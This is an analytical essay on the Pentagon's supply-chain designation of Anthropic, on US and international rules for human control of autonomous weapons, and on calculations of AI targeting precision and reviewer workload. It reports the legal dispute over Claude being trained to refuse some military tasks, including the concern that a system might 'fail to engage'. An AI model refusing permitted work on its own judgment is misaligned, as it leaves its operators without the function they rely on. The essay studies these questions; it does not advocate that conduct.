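The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. Her case concerned section 3252 of Title 10, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a national security system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or otherwise subvert it. She held that Anthropic did not fit that definition and that the designation was arbitrary. She also held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment by denying it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

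Lin drew much of her evidence from officials' behavior. Hegseth had considered using the Defense Production Act, which would have implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael told Amodei in an email about a contract that "we are very close here." Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, its newer model. Lin thought none of this was consistent with a real fear of sabotage, though she agreed the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

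The D.C. Circuit ruled for the government on September 25, by two votes to one, under section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The statute's definition of supply chain risk refers to "any person" instead of "an adversary", and it covers not only sabotage but also the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product so as to deny or disrupt its function. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive, and that training Claude to refuse tasks was enough. In a passage that RedState quotes, he wrote that the court had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions". National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on what a supplier does to a product's function, not on why.

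Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor would now have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat. MeriTalk reports that, in her view, Congress meant to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, rather than deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Some summaries of the litigation get these points wrong. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reverses Henderson's position. The Congressional Research Service wrote that the appeals court undid Lin's preliminary injunction in April, when it had only declined to suspend the designation under the other law.

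Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) points out that both readings of the statutes can stand because one statute refers to an "adversary" and the other to "any person." That difference does not explain why the courts disagreed about free speech. Lin concluded that officials were punishing Anthropic for airing the dispute in public, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that they had excluded it for refusing a contract term. The courts differed partly because Lin was also judging Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Her explanation is more convincing for those measures, because a disagreement over military contract terms gives no reason to stop a contractor from using Claude in unrelated civilian work. The D.C. Circuit's explanation is at least plausible for the narrower exclusion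 from the Pentagon's own supply chain.

Lin's permanent injunction blocks the broader measures, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it. On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that covers practically every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

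If the ruling survives, a supplier that enforces a limit by training its model will give the Pentagon a legal ground for excluding it, while a supplier that cannot enforce the limit will have to trust the customer to respect it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) notes that the reasoning could apply to any American company whose restrictions conflict with what the military wants to do.

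### Who should decide

The government has a serious argument about authority. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, the think tank that filed the only outside brief on the government's side, argues that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the public. Nobody elected Amodei, and if Anthropic may rule out autonomous weapons, another supplier may rule out operations supporting a particular ally. Commanders would then have to plan around the opinions of every company whose software they use.

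The government is also worried about reliability. The institute argues that a vendor that can withhold, alter, or attach conditions to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Katsas similarly thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defense system supported by Claude might "fail to engage". An air defense crew should know a supplier's policy before an attack begins.

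Anthropic replied that the Pentagon, not private companies, has the authority to make military decisions. On this view, the Pentagon could buy something else, and the company was only limiting what it would sell Claude for, much as a manufacturer can rate a crane for ten tons without trying to run the building site. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was mostly about the product's limits. He accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defense, but said that today's most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough to power them.

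The comparison works less well for surveillance. Anthropic's warning that Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended is about the product, but its objection that AI surveillance could undermine democratic values is a political judgment. The government's complaint about unelected executives is therefore stronger here, even for people who share Anthropic's politics.

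The Pentagon can test a model before deploying it and reject one that refuses too much. Testing will not find every problem, but language models can also fail for reasons unrelated to anyone's usage policy, by misjudging a situation or departing from their developers' goals. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. A commander who cannot tolerate an unexpected refusal should be reluctant to rely on any current language model at that point in an operation, whoever supplies it.

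If elected officials ought to set the limits, the Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could write the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law or restrict funding for particular uses of AI. Such a law would answer the objection about unelected executives and apply to every supplier's model. Someone with access to the classified network would still have to check that the Pentagon was obeying it, but inspectors general and congressional committees are more likely to get that access than a software company.

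## What the rules require of the human

When a supplier cannot enforce its own limits, the only remaining limits are the rules that bind the armed forces. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons does not require a human in the loop, although American officials often summarize the rules that way. The most detailed duties on people who approve attacks come from a 1977 treaty that the United States has never ratified.

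### The Pentagon's directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. It replaced the department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and kept its central clause, which requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...".

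The clause governs design, so a weapon complies if it allows people to exercise judgment, whether or not they do. A separate clause requires the people who authorize or operate the weapon to take "appropriate care" and obey the law of war. According to the Congressional Research Service, a person who assesses the surroundings and decides to deploy a weapon has exercised judgment even if the weapon then operates by itself, so the judgment requirement does not mean that a human must be in the loop or approve each shot. The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the phrase "human in the loop" appears in neither the policy clauses nor the definitions.

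Under the directive's more precise definitions, a weapon is autonomous even if a human on the loop can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a given model. An officer who sends a weapon to destroy a particular convoy is therefore using it semi-autonomously, while one who sends it to destroy any military truck it finds on the highway is using an autonomous weapon.

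The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is the closest the directive comes to requiring a human in the loop. But the definition only sorts weapons into categories, and the Pentagon may still build autonomous ones. It also does not specify how the operator must select a target, so an officer who glances at a flag for one second and accepts it has made a selection.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Among other things, the officials check that the design allows appropriate human judgment and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. Before fielding, the officials also require a completed legal review and a plan for monitoring the weapon in use. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the whole process in cases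 of urgent military need.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this review. Some autonomous weapons are also exempt, mainly operator-supervised defenses that protect bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. These may select materiel targets, such as incoming missiles, but not people.

### Software that only recommends targets

An official described the 2023 revision as "a clarification, not a major change", according to DoD ManTech. Both versions exclude cyber tools, mines and unarmed platforms. The 2023 text also excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous "systems that are not weapon systems", a clarification that matters a good deal for decision-support systems.

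Whether the directive covers the Maven Smart System depends on whether Maven is a weapon system. The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, people and services they need to be self-sufficient. Software that serves many units and fires nothing falls more naturally outside that definition, though a lawyer could argue that targeting software is related equipment. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon gives this argument some support, because it covers weapons that identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritize them. Maven does much of this, but the definition treats these as functions of a weapon. If Maven is not a weapon system, the directive covers the truck detector when engineers build it into a missile's guidance, but probably not when it marks trucks on an analyst's screen.

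If the directive covered Maven, the system would still be exempt from the senior review as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. It would need realistic testing, an interface that trained operators readily understand, and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. These would all help a reviewer, but the directive does not limit how many flags a reviewer may receive in an hour or set a minimum time for reviewing each one.

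Software that makes recommendations does come under the Pentagon's general principles for AI, which have less force. In 2021 the department issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI, including oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the congressional watchdog's review of ten AI projects, told NPR in a story published by the public radio station KJZZ that the memo is "not a department instruction". Of the ten officials who answered her team's survey, four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to the same story. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so the answers may improve. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten positions.

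The directive is also limited to the Defense Department. As the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic points out, it does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active part in armed drone operations. If a supplier sells the same detector to both, the directive covers only the Defense Department's use of it.

### The changes of 2026

In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), requires the new version to ensure the adoption of AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". It holds commanders accountable for lawful use but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a human on the loop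 could satisfy. The deadline passed in September with no public sign of an update, so the 2023 version is the latest available.

The Pentagon had already revised its doctrine on choosing targets in April, without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter on the future that describes current practice as "human in the loop" and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also states that such use of AI requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. The public can read only the 2018 version of the doctrine.

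A Pentagon official responded that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This may well describe what American forces do today, but the department can change that practice without breaking any published rule. The statement also leaves the department to decide which decisions are critical.

### Verifying, doubting and canceling

The law of armed conflict applies whatever software an army uses. Its most detailed rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty whose definition of "attack" covers defensive fire. More than 170 states are parties, including Britain, Russia and Ukraine. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel did neither. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), customary law, which binds states without a treaty, includes most of the same duties.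 The United States accepts many of them, though not always in the treaty's wording.

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Suppose an analyst has accepted the flag on the truck, confirming that it is a truck, and a targeting officer now wants to nominate it. The officer needs to know whether it contributes to the enemy's military action and whether destroying it would bring a definite advantage, which depends on things like where it was loaded and whom it supplies. If the truck is parked and another sensor could settle this in ten minutes, waiting is feasible and the officer should wait. Running a second model on the same footage would add little. The commander can rely on the staff's checks, since nobody could repeat all of them, but must have reason to think that someone made them.

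Article 51 protects civilians from attack unless they are taking a direct part in hostilities, and bans attacks not directed at a specific military objective. A commander who approved a hundred flags at once, knowing that nobody had checked each one, would probably violate it even if most of the flags were correct.

Article 50 adds that in case of doubt, a person counts as a civilian. The detector's score of 0.8 applies to the label "truck", not to the driver's status. Even a score for "fighter" would not necessarily remove the doubt, because the treaty gives no percentage at which doubt ends. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. The Pentagon's law of war manual used to state that customary law contained no such presumption, but since July 2023 it has instructed commanders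 to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A targeting officer therefore needs a way to record doubt, which a screen with only "accept" and "reject" does not offer.

Planners must also take all feasible precautions in choosing the weapon and the method of attack to avoid or at least minimize harm to civilians. They must not launch an attack if they expect that harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software that ranks aircraft by time to strike, distance and fuel, as CSIS described, cannot settle this choice. The person who picks from the ranking must also consider the expected civilian harm, and may have to pick a slower aircraft because it carries a smaller bomb.

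The duty to cancel or suspend an attack applies when it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one, or that the expected civilian harm has become excessive. This part of Article 57 isn't limited to planners, so it can fall on a pilot or anyone else with the power to stop the attack. If the analyst sees sacks of flour in the truck two minutes after approval, the duty is of little use unless they know a strike is coming and can reach someone able to call it off.

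None of these duties requires a human in the loop at the moment of firing, but they apply to identifiable decisions, and a person does not fulfil them just by clicking to approve. They also depend on what people could reasonably know at the time, so a commander who made sensible checks and relied on a flag that proved wrong has not necessarily broken the law. Many states read "feasible" as whatever is practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so an officer with two minutes owes less checking than one with two days. This gives an army some reason to claim that time was short in every case.

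### Meaningful human control

Critics of autonomous weapons wanted a standard that formal approval alone could not satisfy. In 2013, the British advocacy group Article 36, named after the protocol's rule on reviewing new weapons, proposed "meaningful human control" over individual attacks. In its papers that year, the group argued that the people responsible need adequate information about the area, the weapon's likely effects, and why a particular object has been suggested as a target. It also argued that a person must take a positive action to start the attack, and that those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the result.

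The phrase "individual attacks" makes this stricter than the Pentagon's directive, under which one decision to deploy a weapon may cover many targets. The part about information also applies to decision-support systems. A targeting officer who sees a truck's location and a recommendation, but not the reason for it, would fail the test even with unlimited time. The group did not say how much information is adequate, so states could adopt its phrase and still disagree about the amount.

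The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define control more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018) by setting two conditions. Tracking means that the system, including the people in it, responds to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. Tracing means that one can trace the outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

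Suppose the commander approves the strike on the truck. We can test tracking by changing a fact that ought to matter and checking whether the result changes. If the truck had been carrying flour to an aid warehouse, the detector would have drawn the same box. An analyst might have noticed the sacks, but if the only question on the screen was whether the object was a truck, the analyst would still have clicked "accept". Unless someone else checked the cargo, the commander would have received the same brief and approved the same strike. The approval therefore fails the tracking condition, even though a human approved every step. It would have passed, at least for that fact, if the analyst could have put the nomination on hold with a note about the sacks.

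The tracing condition requires one person to understand both the detector and their own responsibility for the strikes it contributes to. The commander is the obvious candidate, having signed the order and knowing that others will hold the signer responsible, but may misread a score of 0.8 as an 80 percent chance that the truck belongs to the enemy. The analyst may know the detector's errors well, including which farm trucks it confuses with military ones, without knowing that accepted flags lead to strikes. Training the commander in what the score means could fix this, as could telling the analyst how the flags are used.

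The two conditions differ from a requirement for a "human in the loop". An air defense crew might satisfy both without approving individual shots if it understood its system, switched it on only when hostile missiles were the likely targets, and watched for airliners. The account's weakness is that people have to agree on which reasons are relevant before anyone can apply it, and an officer and an aid worker may disagree about the truck.

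### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed human control for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed the principle that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. By 2025, working drafts from the group of government experts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which looks like a compromise between the American term and the term its critics prefer. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, the experts reached consensus on the elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

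The conference ended on November 21 after negotiations through the night. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed opening formal treaty negotiations, but the proposal failed. Any one of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's objections over procedure had already forced several meetings to be cancelled that week.

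The parties instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty was still possible, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The mandate is a step forward because the experts now have to write an instrument rather than discuss one, but the countries that opposed binding rules can block them again in 2028.

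Even a strong treaty might not cover software that flags potential targets. The talks concern weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention, so the software is probably outside their scope if an officer approves each target, however quickly.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration covers decision-support systems. Endorsing states agree that their personnel should take appropriate care, and that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and reduce the risk of automation bias, the tendency to follow machine advice when it is wrong. These commitments are sensible and address the reviewer's situation, but the declaration is not legally binding and provides no way to check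 whether states comply.

The European Union's AI Act has more specific rules on human oversight. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so an army using the truck detector only to find targets would not have to comply. A European police force that bought the detector might have to, depending on the use.

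### What Congress has required

Congress mostly requires the Pentagon to report on autonomous weapons. Through 2029, the Pentagon must send the defense committees an annual account of the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service. The defense act for fiscal 2026 also requires it to notify Congress of any waiver under the directive. These laws keep legislators informed but don't require a person to decide anything.

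Some members of Congress have proposed further requirements. Two bills from 2023 would have barred the use of federal money to launch nuclear weapons with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control, but Congress passed neither. In the current Congress, members have introduced S. 4113 in the Senate, which the Congressional Research Service lists as related legislation.

On this point, the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal 2027 mainly addresses organization. Section 917 would authorize a new command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The section would not require human approval of an attack, and the final act may not include it.

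### Can anyone fail an "appropriate" standard?

The case for flexible wording starts with missile defense. If thirty missiles approach a ship, the crew may have only seconds to respond, and the ship could be sunk if a person had to approve each interception. The crew can use its judgment better earlier, when it decides whether to switch the system on, in what area and against what kinds of object. For this reason, the US government argued in a 2018 paper that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and situation. A fixed rule could also make review worse, because an operator who has to click forty times might have less time to think than one who makes a single careful decision about where a weapon may operate.

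Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive's wording recognizes the value of human judgment, but criticized the Pentagon for leaving that wording as ambiguous as it was in 2012. The ambiguity makes the requirement hard to fail in practice. If an officer spends three seconds on a target, the Pentagon can reply that this was an appropriate level of judgment in the circumstances, and an outsider has no published minimum to compare it with.

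This objection is mostly right about the phrase but less so about the rest of the directive, which can be violated if, for example, a program office fails to submit an autonomous weapon for senior review or a weapon keeps attacking outside its permitted area. The directive's drafters covered missile defense in a specific exemption, limited to materiel targets and to systems with a supervising operator. This weakens missile defense as an argument for vagueness, because the drafters evidently could write precise terms for an urgent case.

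The Pentagon could keep "appropriate" as the general principle and set a minimum for each system that specifies what the reviewer must see, how much time each item gets and when the reviewer must refuse. For a ship's missile defense, the minimum could allow a few seconds to review a whole salvo. For a strike on a parked truck, it could require a second source on who is using the truck, and an officer who approved the strike without one would have failed to meet the minimum.

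## Calculating what the reviewer is given

A minimum review time for each flag means little unless someone knows how many flags arrive in a shift and how many are correct. A short calculation gives both numbers from three facts about the detector and where it is used.

### From base rate to precision

Besides the base rate of military vehicles, the calculation needs the hit rate, the share of military vehicles that the detector flags, and the false-alarm rate, the share of all other vehicles that it flags by mistake. Then:

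precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ [(base rate × hit rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate]

In an invented example, drones film 100,000 vehicles on a highway during one eight-hour shift, 200 of them military. The detector flags 90 percent of the military vehicles and 1 percent of the rest. That makes 180 correct flags and 998 false alarms, so precision is 180 out of 1,178, or about 15 percent.

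Even a 1 percent false-alarm rate produces 998 false alarms when it applies to 99,800 civilian vehicles. The supplier could truthfully call this detector 99 percent accurate, because it sorts 98,982 of the 100,000 vehicles correctly. A detector that never flagged anything would score 99.8 percent on the same measure.

Raising the hit rate to 100 percent would barely help, since precision would still be only 17 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise precision to 64 percent. Without either change, the detector would have a precision of 99 percent on a test range where half the vehicles are military.

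Some American planners rely on the base rate when they think about a war at sea. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes the argument that once civilian ships have had time to leave an area, a detector that can only tell that something is there may be good enough. If 80 percent of the remaining vessels were hostile, a detector that flagged every vessel would have a precision of 80 percent, but it would also flag every fishing boat that had stayed. High precision does not protect the crew of such a boat, whose safety depends on the false-alarm rate and on whoever reviews the flag.

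### Adding the reviewer

Suppose the reviewer on the highway approves 95 percent of the correct flags and rejects 90 percent of the false alarms. The reviewer then approves about 171 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, so 37 percent of the 271 flags that go to the next stage are still wrong.

If the reviewer defers to the software and the approval rates rise to 98 percent for military vehicles and 40 percent for civilian ones, about 576 items pass, and 69 percent of them are wrong. The reviewer now misses about four military vehicles instead of nine, but approves four times as many civilian ones. A commander who heard only about missed targets might think the review had improved.

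Neither reviewer can catch the 20 military vehicles that the detector never flagged. *Assessment of Faster R-CNN in Man-Machine collaborative search* (2019), an experiment in which people and a detector searched images for armed individuals, divides misses into search errors, where the observer never looked at the target, and recognition errors, where the observer looked and judged wrongly. It counts a target that the detector scores below the threshold as a search error. In the highway example, the 20 unflagged vehicles are search errors, and the nine that the careful reviewer rejected are recognition errors, the only ones that better reviewer training could reduce.

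Finding the 20 would take a lot of checking, because they are hidden among 98,822 unflagged vehicles, about one in 4,900. Someone who checked a random thousand would have less than a one in five chance of finding any. It would make more sense to start with vehicles that scored just below the threshold, though a truck under a camouflage net may have scored close to zero.

### When a second reviewer helps

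Suppose the unit adds a second reviewer with the careful reviewer's approval rates, and a flag passes only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely, 1 percent of the false alarms get past both. About 162 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones pass, and the share of approved flags that are wrong falls from 37 percent to 6 percent, but the two reviewers together reject 18 military vehicles instead of nine. The extra work is modest because the second reviewer looks only at the 271 items that the first approved.

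Errors by software and human reviewers are often not independent, because some images are hard for everyone. *Deep Learning for Recognizing Mobile Targets in Satellite Imagery* (2020) tested an excavator detector, and only 81 percent of its detections were correct. Many of the false detections were similar-looking ground graders. A person reviewing the same image may well make the same mistake, and so may a second reviewer. The share of correct detections rose to 91 percent after the researchers retrained the software with graders as a separate class, and human reviewers could presumably learn the difference too.

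A shared label causes a similar problem, because both reviewers see a box already labeled "truck". A shared database can be worse. Suppose both reviewers look up the truck's destination and find an army depot, but an aid agency took over the building two years ago and nobody updated the entry. Both will approve the flag, however carefully they work. If the reviewers always make the same mistakes, adding the second changes nothing, and 37 percent of the items both approve are still wrong. If the second reviewer approves half of the false alarms that got past the first, about 50 remain, five times as many as with independent errors.

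The second reviewer is therefore most useful when they have different information, such as radar or a recent report from the ground, and don't know what the first decided. But if one approval out of two is enough, two reviewers do worse than one even when their errors are independent, because about 369 items pass and 51 percent of them are wrong.

### Seconds per flag

A reviewer with 1,178 flags in an eight-hour shift (28,800 seconds) has about 24 seconds for each, assuming no breaks and flags that arrive evenly. The reviewer has to open the footage, look at the vehicle, compare it with anything else on the map and decide. Waiting ten minutes for another sensor, as the law might require for a parked truck, would use up the time for about 25 flags.

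CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System makes validating the software's labels "quick and straightforward". A good interface leaves the reviewer more of the 24 seconds to look at the truck, but it also makes it easier to approve the truck without checking.

The Army's ambitions imply similar review times. Probasco reports that the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. She also reports that Army leaders wanted firing units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" in an hour, choosing and dismissing targets. If 20 people shared those decisions and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. If one commander also had to review every decision, the commander would have 3.6 seconds for each.

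By 2026 the volumes had grown. GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, puts the Maven system's capacity at about 1,000 targets a day before the military added large language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson worries that people are losing the ability to verify or cross-check what they approve. Spending ten minutes on each of 5,000 targets would take 833 hours, or about 104 people working eight-hour shifts. Because the 5,000 figure is a capacity, it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a target, but a unit that used the full capacity with a small staff could not have checked much.

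### Buying more time

A unit that finds 24 seconds too short can raise the threshold. The hit rates and false-alarm rates in this table are again invented, but the trade-off is typical.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Never flagged | Seconds per flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 5% | 194 | 4,990 | 4% | 6 | 6 |
| Middle | 90% | 1% | 180 | 998 | 15% | 20 | 24 |
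| High | 70% | 0.2% | 140 | 200 | 41% | 60 | 85 |

With the high threshold, the reviewer has more than three times as long for each flag, and the flags are more reliable, but the detector misses 60 military vehicles instead of 20. Which threshold is better depends on the use. If a flag can lead quickly to a strike, the high threshold is probably right. An officer searching for aid trucks to protect would want the low threshold and enough colleagues to review the additional flags.

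Maven's users could choose a confidence threshold early on. In C4ISRNET's *What the Pentagon is learning from its massive machine learning project* (2018), Lieutenant Colonel Garry Floyd, the project's deputy chief, described a "slide rule" of confidence. Some operators might want to see only detections scored at 80 percent or higher, while others might go down to 20 percent to find things a person wouldn't normally notice. Floyd said the algorithm had a couple of times already picked up things that people missed. Two units using the same software at different thresholds could have had very different precision.

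Adding reviewers keeps the misses at 20. Three reviewers would have 73 seconds for each flag, and thirteen would have a little over five minutes. But analysts are scarce, and adding more of them doesn't make the flags more precise, so each of the thirteen would still be looking mostly at civilian vehicles.

The unit could instead review a random sample. A reviewer who checked 200 flags would have 144 seconds for each and could estimate the precision to within about five percentage points. That is enough for a traffic count, because the unit can correct the total without knowing which flags were wrong, but not for targeting, where someone has to decide what to do with the other 978 flags. Passing them on unreviewed would send about 830 civilian vehicles to the next stage, and dropping them would lose about 150 military ones.

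A better detector can reduce both misses and false alarms, but building one requires collecting and labeling new pictures. Floyd said staff at Africa Command retrained Maven's first algorithm there six times in five days. If it mistook a palm tree for a person, the analyst could press a button marked "train AI", which sent the surrounding frames to be labeled again. Like the review of flags, the button mostly helps correct false alarms.

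### What is public about Maven's accuracy

The published figures for Maven's detectors generally come without a base rate or a false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot put them into the formula. They are also hard to compare. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats a Defense One report that a week after the first combat trials, the algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect. Both can be true, because "accuracy" may count objects the software correctly ignored, while Kraus's figure is about precision. The conditions may also have differed.

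Kraus also reports that during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. A detector that is usually wrong can still be useful if it catches what people miss and they have time to check its detections.

The best-known comparison with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report, summarized in *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*. In tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, against 84 percent for human analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven's accuracy was lower outside deserts. If these are hit rates, the software alone would find 120 of the 200 military vehicles on the highway and the analysts 168. If their misses were independent, the two together would find about 187, but the analysts would have to look at all 100,000 vehicles, which is the work the software is supposed to save them.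 The summary gives no false-alarm rate for either.

A detector's accuracy in a particular terrain seems to matter more than its average accuracy. Manson told The Wire China that accuracy fell to 30 percent or lower when the military took algorithms that worked in deserts to the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. Early in the war in Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The algorithms failed to recognize objects in snow and could not distinguish working tanks from those with their turrets blown off. The scores recovered as vendors retrained the models on new satellite images, but that took time. Probasco found that soldiers noticed performance falling when the weather changed, and that operators switched off algorithms whose accuracy had dropped. This is good evidence that experienced users can tell when a detector is failing, at least when the drop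 in accuracy is large.

In August 2024, Brigadier General John Cogbill, deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave a speech on the corps' attempt to become "the Army's first AI-enabled corps" (MeriTalk, 2024). He graded the Maven Smart System a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*. He said that people stand over the analysts as they confirm or reject labels such as "tank". He also said that the corps measures performance every 90 days against a 2020 baseline and that performance improves every time, but he gave no scores. The check he described has a weakness, because an analyst who has just read the word "tank" may be too ready to agree.

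The newer information is mostly about ships and drones, and it is not encouraging. Manson says that the military showed General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, an algorithm that could recognize a Chinese destroyer, but that accuracy at sea is still unsatisfactory despite an enormous amount of data. On a boat with a single camera, a drop of spray can interrupt tracking. She also reports that automatic target recognition on board autonomous drones has not succeeded so far. The demonstration for Caine showed that the software could recognize a destroyer, but measuring its false-alarm rate requires tests on many vessels that are not destroyers.

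More than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System, according to a Pentagon official (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Yet there seem to be no public figures for 2025 or 2026 on its hit and false-alarm rates by terrain, the thresholds units choose, or the share of flags reviewers approve. Some of these figures must exist, since the corps keeps its 90-day baselines and Probasco names a contractor hired to test the system continuously. Kraus notes that the project has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years. The military has a fair reason to hide which objects its detectors confuse, because an enemy could exploit that. But without the figures, outsiders cannot confirm that the software has made targeting more accurate, and *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that it has.

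An inspector with access could learn a lot from two numbers, the precision of the flags and the share that reviewers approve. On the highway, 15 percent of flags are correct. If reviewers approve 49 percent of flags, more than two thirds of their approvals must be wrong, even if they approve every correct flag. The inspector could work this out without knowing which approvals are wrong. The inspector could not use the same calculation to clear a unit that approves 15 percent of flags, because its reviewers may be approving the wrong ones. Finding that out takes a test with known answers.

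## Testing how well people check machine advice

Researchers test how well people check machine advice by giving them something to identify, along with a recommendation that is sometimes wrong, and counting their mistakes. Automation bias includes following wrong advice, as when a reviewer accepts a flag on a bus because the box is labeled "truck", and failing to act because the machine gave no alert. Algorithm aversion is rejecting advice that is right, as when a reviewer tired of false alarms dismisses a flag on a real rocket launcher.

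The results vary widely. In one experiment, military cadets gave in to wrong advice about one time in twelve. In another, people changed their answer more than half the time when a robot contradicted them at random. The tasks differed in several ways, but the most important difference is probably whether people had good evidence of their own.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

The experiment closest to a reviewer's job is in *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had to say whether each belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They could tell from the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten rounds, with seven or ten seconds for each aircraft.

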